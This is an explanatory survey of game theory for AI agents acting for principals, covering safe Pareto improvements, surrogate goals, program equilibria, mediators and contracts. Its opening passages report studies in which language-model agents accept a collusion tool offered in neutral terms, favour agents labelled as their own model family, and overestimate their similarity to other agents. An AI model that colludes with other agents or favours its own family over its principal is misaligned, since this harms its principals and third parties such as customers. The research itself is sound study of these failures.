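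Models don't reliably recognise an invitation to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models that refused an explicitly unfair secret tool accepted the same capability when it was described in neutral terms. Recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed this pattern. A developer who tested only the explicit offer would overestimate how well these models resist collusion.

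Better control would not prevent collusion against outsiders, such as a sellers' cartel, because the colluding agents' principals benefit from it.

### Agents that favour their own model

Agents built on the same model may find it easier to cooperate, but they may also favour each other for reasons their principals don't share. Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were, on average, more considerate towards agents from their own family. Grok was less considerate towards other Grok agents.

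In one setting, Claude shared resources with another agent in 51% of cases when that agent was GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8", but in only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5". Only the label, not the underlying model, had a clear effect, so a rival might get better terms by mislabelling its agent. Claude rated the two models about equally capable and usually justified its choices without mentioning the other agent's identity.

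Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. This is unfair to the customers, and it also fails the lender if the agent turns away good borrowers. However, Claude's bias was close to zero in two of the seven settings, and the gap in another did not replicate. The experiments also did not establish what motivated the behaviour they measured.

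Similarity can help loyal agents escape a prisoner's dilemma if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $p$. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected value of $3p$ and defecting has an expected value of $p + 5(1 - p)$, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is above about 71%. Many game theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

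*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models how similar they were to the other player could induce cooperation, though the effect varied greatly between models. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar. An agent that overestimates similarity may cooperate with a defector and leave its principal with nothing.

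Labels can also divide a mixed group. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) varied the model-family labels shown to agents to test whether the agents would form factions. But *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that arbitrary group labels alone had little effect once a decision had a cost. Agents mostly copied the favouritism they had observed, and showed almost none after seeing members treat everyone equally. Model families may carry associations that arbitrary groups lack, which could explain why Cassel and colleagues found a strong effect from the label alone.

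### Where control and cooperation support each other

A promise made through an agent is only as good as the agent's reliability. In the earlier two-year dispute, war was worth 120 to A, and B could prevent it by giving A 100 this year and credibly promising 30 next year. If B's agent keeps the promise with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves A only 10, A expects

$$100 + 30q + 10(1 - q) = 110 + 20q.$$

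A therefore keeps the peace only if $q$ is at least one half. This means both sides benefit if B's agent reliably follows its instructions, provided B can't later instruct it to break the promise.

Tools that make agents readable can also help with both control and cooperation, because a principal can check what its agent is trying to do and a rival can check what the agent has promised. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* lists such tools among possible ways to reduce conflict. It also suggests avoiding training environments that select for spite, which would make an agent harm others even when its principal gains nothing.

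How much a rival needs to read depends on the agreement. DiGiovanni notes that some safe agreements require each agent to verify how the other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, which could reveal a principal's whole bargaining strategy. He asks whether a surrogate goal might require less checking, because a rival could just verify that the agent's goal had changed.

The table lists the expected effects of these interventions. "Proof" means that a worked example proves an effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

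| Intervention | Effect on control failures | Effect on cooperation failures | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make agents more loyal | Fewer | More in some one-off dilemmas, fewer where rivals rely on promises | Proof |
| Train agents to keep secrets | Fewer leaks, but more needless refusals | More where rivals need to verify claims | Experiment in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* for control, proof for cooperation |
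| Ban goal changes without approval | Fewer | More if the ban blocks surrogate goals | Argument by DiGiovanni |
| Give agents surrogate goals | More if agents pursue them outside threats | Less damage from threats | Argument by DiGiovanni |
| Let agents make binding commitments | More if agents exceed their authority | Fewer with reliable promises, more with clashing demands | Argument for control, proof for cooperation |
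| Let principals revoke commitments | Fewer lasting mistakes | More, because promises are weaker | Argument |
| Make agents better at cooperating | More if they collude against principals | Fewer | Proof, with experiments on collusion in *Sticky Collusion* |
| Train agents to cooperate selectively | Less exploitation by defectors | Fewer in repeated games | Experiment in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* |
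| Show agents each other's model family | More if they favour their own | More between families | Experiments by Cassel and colleagues |
| Tell agents how similar they are | More if they overestimate similarity | Fewer for some models | Argument for control, experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* for cooperation |
| Make agents readable to principals and rivals | Fewer | Fewer, unless fear of exposing secrets prevents a deal | Argument |
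| Avoid training that selects for spite | Fewer | Fewer | Argument by the Center on Long-Term Risk |

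## Safe Pareto improvements: agreements that leave no principal worse off

In the commitment race described earlier, two AIs that each demand 60 out of 100 fight and get nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing on a split beforehand. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects to get 60 without an agreement. No split of 100 gives both that much, so even an equal split, which an observer would see as an obvious improvement, looks like a concession to both AIs.

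*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes two further difficulties. The parties may have no idea how the game would go without an agreement, so they can't tell whether an agreement would be better. And a party that privately expects less than 60 has a reason to claim it expects 60, since this may get it a better offer.

In a safe Pareto improvement, the parties replace the original game with one that they should play in the same way, but in which every outcome is at least as good for each of them as the corresponding outcome of the original. They can accept the new game without settling their dispute or agreeing on who would have won the original.

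### The definition and its two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for principals who delegate a game to agents. Write $\Pi(G)$ for the outcome that the agents reach when their principals tell them to play the game $G$. The principals don't know what this will be. They may not even be able to give it probabilities, because they delegated the decision to agents who understand it better. A changed game $G'$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $G$ if

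$$\hat{u}^i(\Pi(G')) \geq \hat{u}^i(\Pi(G))$$

for every principal $i$, with certainty. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' own payoffs, even if $G'$ gives the agents different ones.

To check this without knowing $\Pi$, we need some link between how the agents play the two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions.

One assumption is that agents ignore strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever the other players do. Agents never choose such an action, and deleting it does not change what they choose. Deleting one action can make another dominated, so we can repeat the step.

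The other assumption is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if we can pair up their actions so that a payoff of $v$ in one game always corresponds to $mv + b$ in the other, where $m$ is positive and each player has its own $m$ and $b$. Like the earlier normalisation, this rescaling changes nobody's preferences, even between gambles. If the actions can be paired in several ways, all of them lead to the same payoffs.

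Both assumptions can fail. Defecting dominates cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but sensible agents may cooperate if they play it repeatedly. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that in most games the first assumption requires agents who can't make further commitments, delegate again or play repeatedly. This is awkward for AI agents, whose ability to make commitments is a large part of the reason to think such agreements feasible. The principals must be able to bind agents that can't bind themselves any further.

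The second assumption fails if labels affect play. An agent might back down from a real war but not from a clash on paper, even if the payoffs were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game, so two games with different contexts would not count as the same. That protects the assumption but means it applies to fewer games.

### Chicken with Concede

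In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a third action, Concede, for player 2 only. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding always gives player 2 less than swerving, so by the first assumption player 2 never concedes. Each player hopes to dare while the other swerves, which gives the player who dares 5. If both expect 5, no fixed agreement will satisfy them, because they would need a total of 10 and the highest total in the table is 8.

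They can still agree to play a token game first. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect except through a contract, which specifies what the players must then do and pay. The contract turns each original payoff $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$.

| What the players write | Original payoffs | Promised actions | Side payment | New payoffs |
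|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | A shared lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 writes "dare" | 5, 1 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 writes "dare" | 1, 5 | Player 1 swerves, player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | Player 1 swerves, player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

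In the last three rows, player 2 promises an action that it would never take without payment. Conceding raises the total payoff to 8, and the payment determines how the players split it. In the first row, the lottery gives each player an expected payoff of $\frac{5}{12} \times (-9) + \frac{7}{12} \times 3 = -2$.

The token game has the same structure as chicken, so by the second assumption each player writes down what it would have done on the road. A player who was going to get 5 still gets 5, and every other payoff rises.

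The contract sometimes makes the players crash because the new game has to resemble the old one. If they promised to swerve whenever both write "dare", they would get 3 each, but a player facing a rival who writes "dare" would then lose nothing by writing it too. The game would no longer resemble the original, and nobody could predict how the players would approach it. The payoff when both write "dare" therefore has to stay bad in proportion to the other payoffs. Among changes that treat the players alike, its best possible value is −2. Squeezing the payoffs closer together would raise it further, but the total can't exceed 8, so the winner would get less than 5.

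### Payments, waste and bets

Side payments can help even when the game has no dominated action like Concede. For example, if none of the outcomes the agents might reach has the highest available total payoff, the players can always arrange a small equal bonus for everyone at every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can transfer payoff without loss and have unlimited budgets.

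It can also help if players promise to destroy some of their own payoff. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, one outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0. The safe improvement has to raise player 1's payoff to 5 but leave player 2's at 0, because any change to player 2's payoffs would either leave it worse off in some outcome or break the game's structure. The promised actions give both players 5, so player 2 destroys its 5. In a two-player game where promised actions alone can't produce a safe improvement, adding destruction can benefit only one of the players.

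Players can also sell a bet to an outsider. In chicken without Concede, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the clash, where they total −18. Side payments can't help, but the players can promise that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and pay 12 each to the holder of a certificate. Each then ends up with $3 - 12 = -9$, the same as in the clash. They sell the certificate beforehand and split the price. If the buyer expects each player to dare one time in six, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the certificate is worth $24/36$, or about 0.67, and each player gains about 0.33 whatever happens.

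This works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive money up front and pay if things go badly. It can produce a safe improvement in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies. Because the buyer profits from a clash, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the buyer can't influence the players. They also assume that the players don't learn the price until the game is over, since the price would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

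### Giving the agents different goals

Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method changes what the agents care about. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it and whether to send the army or only the country's leader. Sending the army is always better, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both countries demand the desert with armies, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

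The governments can instead order both commissions to leave the army at home and to treat two unarmed demands as if they gave each country −3, although they are harmless and actually give each country 1. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make demands just as often. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert one time in four. Under the original orders, this leads to war one time in sixteen and an expected payoff of 0.75 for each country. The new orders raise the expected payoff to 1.

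Each government's order has to be conditional on the other giving the same order. Otherwise, a country could disarm alone, be invaded and get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting this condition through contracts that refer to each other or programs that check each other's code. They prove that such programs can support any safe Pareto improvement as a Nash equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each principal at least what it could secure against hostile rivals.

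Sometimes one principal can make a safe Pareto improvement alone. Suppose two robots share a resource, and robot 1 is tempted to steal it, so robot 2 guards it, which leaves both sides worse off. Principal 1 can forbid its robot to steal, but have it value each remaining outcome as it valued the corresponding outcome when stealing was allowed. The robots then negotiate over which project to work on as they would have before, but robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource.

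### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies this method to threats. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him, so she makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if he carries out that threat, nobody dies.

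Suppose Bob demands 10, threatens a harm of 100 and would carry out the threat 5% of the time if refused. The expected loss from refusing is 5, so Alice's agent refuses, and one time in twenty Alice suffers the full harm. If the agent cares as much about the sphere, it still refuses and Bob still carries out his threat one time in twenty, but Alice loses nothing she originally valued. If Bob would carry out the threat 20% of the time, the agent gives Bob the 10 with or without a surrogate goal, so surrogate goals limit the damage from threats but don't stop extortion.

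The agent has to value the surrogate roughly as much as the real target. If it values the surrogate less, Bob gets more by threatening Alice's life. If it values the surrogate much more, Bob can extort more than before. Baumann also warns against making threats less profitable, because Bob might punish Alice for adopting the surrogate goal by targeting what she originally valued.

This balance is hard to get right when Bob has private information. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), the threatener privately knows how much he would lose by carrying out each threat and picks the one with the smaller loss. In the paper's example, the two losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If they are equal on average, Bob targets the surrogate only half the time. Reducing his loss from the surrogate threat by 2 on average raises this to 92%, but it also makes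 Alice's expected loss of bargaining power about 3.6 times as large. That may still be worthwhile if the threatened harm is very large.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about spheres. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people mostly infer an agent's goals from what it does. An agent that often avoids death, for example, clearly values survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat, so Bob sees no evidence of it. Alice could prove her sincerity by spending resources on preventing spheres, but this is wasteful. AI systems with goals that outsiders can inspect would avoid this problem. Researchers have begun to build surrogate goals into language models.

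Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new goal would be unstable. Once the agent really cares about spheres, it has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals. He admits that it isn't clear how to implement this, since a simple ban on further changes might block ones that later prove useful.

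### Renegotiation

Agents can also keep their goals and add a second round of bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) covers games in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. When it meets another renegotiation program, it computes what the two defaults would do. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. In all other cases, a renegotiation program follows its default.

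For example, two assistants must choose one of three slots for a meeting. The slots give their principals 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 1 and 1, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. If each insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting. Renegotiation lets them fall back on the third slot.

The same approach could replace a war with a lottery. In the earlier dispute, where war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, a lottery with the same odds of winning would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. But the two sides must agree on the odds, and private information about military strength makes that difficult.

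DiGiovanni and colleagues also ask whether each principal would choose to join such an agreement. They assume that anyone who doesn't agree to the same improvement responds to a renegotiation program exactly as they would to the program's default. Under that assumption, adding renegotiation never leaves a principal worse off, and it helps whenever the other side proposes the same improvement. They consider the assumption mild because a rival gains nothing by punishing a program that treats it no differently. In his later agenda, however, DiGiovanni accepts that a rival might look only at whether an agent is willing to use such agreements at all, and bargain harder against agents that are.

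The argument also requires that each side commit without influencing the other's choice and find the other's commitments perfectly credible. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton list both requirements in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the first requirement may not be essential.

Renegotiation partly answers an objection that Oesterheld raised to his own earlier framework. A safe improvement in that framework is better than telling the agents to play the original game, but a principal might have an even better third option. In chicken, for example, a player who can commit to daring before the other moves might prefer that to the token game. DiGiovanni and colleagues' version improves on whatever programs the principals had in mind, rather than on a single default.

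### Choosing among several improvements

A game may have several safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. In Chicken with Concede, the players could divide the extra 2 that conceding produces by adding 1 to every payoff, instead of turning $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$. The winner would then get 6 instead of 5, but a clash would give each player −8 instead of −2. A player prefers this flat bonus exactly when it expects more than 3 from the original game. Overconfident players are the most likely to clash, but in this example, if both are sure of winning, both choose the flat bonus, then dare and get −8 instead of the −2 they would have got under the other agreement.

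Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of actions per player from 3 to 9, to see how often safe improvements exist and how often players disagree about them.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both can gain | Both favour the same one, if both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Token game | 9% | 8% | 61% |
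| Token game with destruction of payoff | 11% | 8% | 61% |
| Token game with payments | 46% | 13% | 37% |
| Different goals for the agents | 6% | 6% | 97% |
| Different goals with payments | 12% | 12% | 39% |

Payments make token-game improvements five times as common, but most of the extra improvements help only one player. Payments also make disagreement more likely, because the players can argue about how much to pay. Giving the agents different goals rarely produces a safe improvement, but when it does, both players nearly always prefer the same one.

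These figures depend on the first assumption. If agents also ignore actions that do worse than some random mixture of others, every method succeeds more often, by about a tenth to a half. As with the earlier simulations of control and cooperation, the games have random payoffs, and real disputes have more structure.

Renegotiation partly solves this problem. Each program can announce a set of acceptable improvements, and a fixed rule picks an outcome that appears in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, principals are willing to announce sets large enough to guarantee each principal its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. That payoff is 1 each in the meeting example and 40 each in the commitment race.

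In many disputes, this guarantee helps little. If any split of 100 is possible, a principal's worst Pareto-optimal outcome gives it nothing, so the guarantee doesn't improve on a war that leaves the two sides with 50 and 30. It matters most when fighting is worse than total surrender, as in a nuclear war. In his agenda, DiGiovanni also reports that the published algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a rival can bargain harder and still receive it. He thinks the fix is simple but has not confirmed it.

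### Harder bargaining when clashes are cheap

Agents who know that a clash has become less harmful may demand more. In the symmetric equilibrium of the commitment race, each AI expects a payoff of 48. Suppose the principals arrange for a clash to be worth 45 to each of them instead of nothing. If the AIs bargain as before, they still clash 4% of the time, and each principal's expected payoff rises to 49.8. But if the AIs take the new clash payoff into account, demanding 60 becomes the dominant strategy. They then clash every time, and each principal gets 45, which is less than the 48 it expected without the improvement.

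Changing the agents' goals is supposed to prevent this, because the agents treat the harmless clash as if it were still worth nothing. In the token game for Chicken with Concede, a clash instead causes the players a real loss, in proportion to the other payoffs, so they have no reason to dare more often.

Neither method controls what the principals do before the game starts. A state that expects a safe agreement might build a more aggressive negotiator or make bolder claims in the meantime. DiGiovanni therefore expects rivals to join only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and he offers two tests:

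- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side did not take part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

Suppose an agent demands 60 because it expects a safe agreement, and sticks to 60 whether or not its rival joins. Had it known the rival would stay out, it would have demanded only 50. This agent passes the first test but fails the second. The rival is no worse off joining than staying out, but if it stays out, it faces a higher demand and a greater risk of real conflict than if the agent had known it would do so. DiGiovanni is unsure whether rivals would insist on foreknowledge independence, which might require developers to plan an AI's training more carefully.

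### Checking and timing

Both tests depend on what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which a rival can't observe. Token games need less checking. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), the players make only promises that others can verify by watching the game, so a court could enforce them. Nobody has to look inside an agent, and the principals could play the token game themselves. But watching the game shows only that the players kept their promises, not that they would have made the same demands without the agreement.

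More transparency makes more improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, a safe improvement exists whenever the agents might otherwise reach an outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. The players agree to replace that outcome with a better one.

Early commitments can rule out these agreements. For instance, an AI that has bound itself to carry out only real threats can't accept a surrogate. The order of commitments matters too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to resist threats has a reason to be careful, because it already cares about the surrogate goal. If it decides first, knowing that a surrogate will soon absorb the damage, it can be reckless.

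This creates a dilemma, because an early surrogate goal is itself a hasty commitment if the agent gets the details wrong. DiGiovanni mostly asks AI developers to keep safe Pareto improvements possible, which he considers less controversial than asking them to implement such agreements. He plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these agreements, and reports anecdotally that most models reason poorly about the subject even when given a lot of background.

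### What a principal keeps

The terms of an agreement can fix the payoffs, but they can't fix how hard the agents bargain.

| | Token game | Different goals for the agent | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shares its principal's preferences | Preserved | Given up on purpose | Preserved |
| Each outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| The agent makes the same demands in the game | Assumed | Assumed | Preserved for a given default program |
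| The principal prepares for the game in the same way | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, including the choice of default |

A principal that changes its agent's goals gives up some control by the earlier measure. In the desert example, the commissions' new payoffs have a correlation of only 0.38 with their countries' payoffs over the four unarmed outcomes, so their individual alignment is 0.44. The agents who liked to defect in the prisoner's dilemma had about the same alignment, but here the countries chose the difference in payoffs and both benefit from it. They also have to give up the power to reverse that choice, since a country that could secretly rearm its commission would threaten the other.

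A safe Pareto improvement can cause a principal to fall behind its rival even though its own payoffs don't drop. If player 1's prize for winning at chicken is 6 instead of 5, the best safe improvement with payments raises player 1's payoff for a clash from −9 to −6 and leaves all of player 2's payoffs unchanged. This is fine for player 2 if it cares only about its own payoffs. But a state that fears a stronger rival would count the rival's gain as a loss, so for that state the change would not be a Pareto improvement.

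The guarantee also leaves out everyone who isn't a player. Two sellers could use a safe improvement to soften a price war, and their customers would pay more. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game a group of agents will play and who may have their own preferences about the result. A regulator in that position could use the same reasoning to look for a change that is safe for the customers, but the sellers would have no reason to agree to it.

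## Mediators, contracts and conditional commitments in theory

Safe Pareto improvements make conflict less harmful without changing how hard the agents bargain. Mediators, contracts and conditional commitments instead change the game so that a selfish agent does best by cooperating. They can work even when each agent has exactly its principal's preferences, so rivals don't have to appoint even-handed agents, which they have little reason to do.

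Most of the examples below use a prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Programs that read each other

When principals submit programs that read each other's code, as in renegotiation, they play a larger game in which the programs are the strategies. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium.

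The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, each gets 2. If only one submits it, that program defects and the other principal gets at most 1. The program is older than Tennenholtz's term, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

Cooperation that depends on exactly matching code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. Agents written separately by two companies would almost never have identical code.

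Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system never proves anything false, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

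Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate. To see why, let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. The code alone is enough to prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true, because finding the proof makes each copy cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the copies find the proof within the limit.

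In practice a rival may only be able to question an agent, or may know only its model family. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a belief about the other's code instead of the code. If the belief contains no information about that code, the principals face the original dilemma and both defect.

Imperfect inspection can also sustain cooperation. Suppose inspection always recognises a cooperative program and catches a defector with probability $q$. Defecting is then worth $q + 3(1 - q) = 3 - 2q$ on average. Cooperating is worth 2, so there is no gain from defecting as long as inspection catches at least half of all defectors.

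### Promises that depend on other promises

People make conditional commitments without computers, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that such promises can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its advertisement, rather than on the resulting price.

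In one example, a divorcing couple are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than any other choice, and it is better than any other choice if the other spouse also hires a flexible one.

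For any game with two players and finitely many strategies, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of conditional commitments and prove that its equilibria include every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can decline them all and play the original game.

Some of these payoffs require a lottery that neither side can rig. For example, the two cars from the beginning could each submit a sealed 1 or 2, after agreeing that car 1 gets the autobahn if the numbers match and car 2 gets it otherwise. A car that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the autobahn, whatever the other submits. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, a lottery gives each player 5, while the best equal payoff in Tennenholtz's program equilibria, where the programs randomise separately,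 is 3.125.

### A mediator that acts for both sides

A mediator can replace both flexible lawyers. In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009), the mediator acts for the agents that hand it their decision, and the others act for themselves. For example, it could announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both hand over their decisions, and defect for an agent that does so alone.

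| | Agent 2 hands over | Agent 2 cooperates itself | Agent 2 defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hands over** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates itself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects itself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 acts for itself, agent 1 gets the same payoff from handing over as from defecting (the top and bottom rows), which is 3 if agent 2 cooperates and 1 if it defects. If agent 2 hands over too, agent 1 gets 2 by handing over and 1 by defecting. Handing over is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and it beats cooperating without handing over in every column. An agent that owes its principal complete loyalty could justify handing over on these grounds alone.

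*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes weak mediators, which recommend actions, from strong mediators, which take them. Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires a strong mediator, because an agent that expects the other to follow a recommendation to cooperate still gets 3 by defecting.

Mediators are harder to design when the players face different payoffs. If agent 2 gets 9 instead of 3 in the dilemma when it defects against a cooperator, the highest total payoff is 9, but agent 1 gets none of it. If the mediator always had agent 1 cooperate and agent 2 defect, agent 1 would refuse to delegate to it, since agent 1 can get 1 by defecting. To give agent 1 an average of 1 while keeping the total as high as possible, the mediator should choose that outcome two times in three and otherwise have agent 1 defect while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 then expects 1 and agent 2 expects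 6.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators alongside agents using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The training used several variants of the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a shared pool. When the mediator maximised only total welfare, agents sometimes refused to hand over their decisions to it, either because its aims conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the agents that had handed over. The researchers fixed this by adding constraints that made handing over worthwhile for each agent.

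### Contracts that attach payments to actions

In the original dilemma, suppose both agents sign a contract under which each pays the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, it gets $0 + 2 = 2$ and the defector gets $3 - 2 = 1$. Cooperating is now strictly better whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because an agent gains only 1 by defecting without the contract.

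A contract can also transfer payoffs from one agent to the other, which a mediator can't. In the lopsided dilemma, agent 2 could pay 4.5 to agent 1 for cooperating, so that they split the total of 9 equally. This works only if payoffs can be transferred, and some can't. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object that is worth more to its owner, who is emotionally attached to it, than to anyone else.

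Payments are less useful when each side promises them separately. According to Tewolde and colleagues, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises don't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The earlier version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. If each agent promises the other 2.1 for cooperating, both cooperate, the payments cancel, and each gets 3.

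But while agent 2's promise stands, agent 1 can instead promise to return whatever agent 2 pays it, and to pay 1.1 to agent 2 if agent 2 cooperates while agent 1 defects. Agent 1 then no longer gains from agent 2's payments, so it defects. Agent 2 foresees this and cooperates, because cooperating gives it 1.1 and defecting gives it 1. Agent 1 ends up with $5 - 1.1 = 3.9$.

Agent 1 can secure almost 4 in this way whatever agent 2 promises, and agent 2 can do the same. Mutual cooperation gives them only 6 in total, so at least one of them can always gain by changing its promise.

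The trick isn't profitable in every prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it yields just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Promises to pay exactly 1 each can then hold, although they leave both agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Requiring both agents to accept the same terms before any payment takes effect is more dependable, because neither can then rewrite its own promise and still benefit from the other's.

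### What the CoopEval theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues bring mediators and contracts together with two older ways of supporting cooperation, repeated play and reputation. Take any one-off game with a Nash equilibrium $s^*$, and suppose that every player would prefer some other combination of actions $a$:

$$u^i(a) > u^i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

By the paper's Theorem 1, the players can get the payoffs of $a$ in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or contracts. The same holds under repetition or reputation if the chance of another round is high enough.

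In all the proofs, everyone plays $a$ under the threat that if anyone deviates, everyone goes back to $s^*$. The mediator above carries out the threat at once, by defecting on behalf of an agent if it is the only one to hand over its move. In repeated play, the players carry out the threat in later rounds. A defector gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round, so cooperation holds if the chance of another round is at least one half.

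Under reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. Agents also need to know how their partners' earlier partners behaved, because otherwise they can't tell an agent that exploited a cooperator from one that punished a defector. If agents see only their partners' own past interactions, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for Nash equilibria, in which players may threaten punishments they wouldn't want to carry out.

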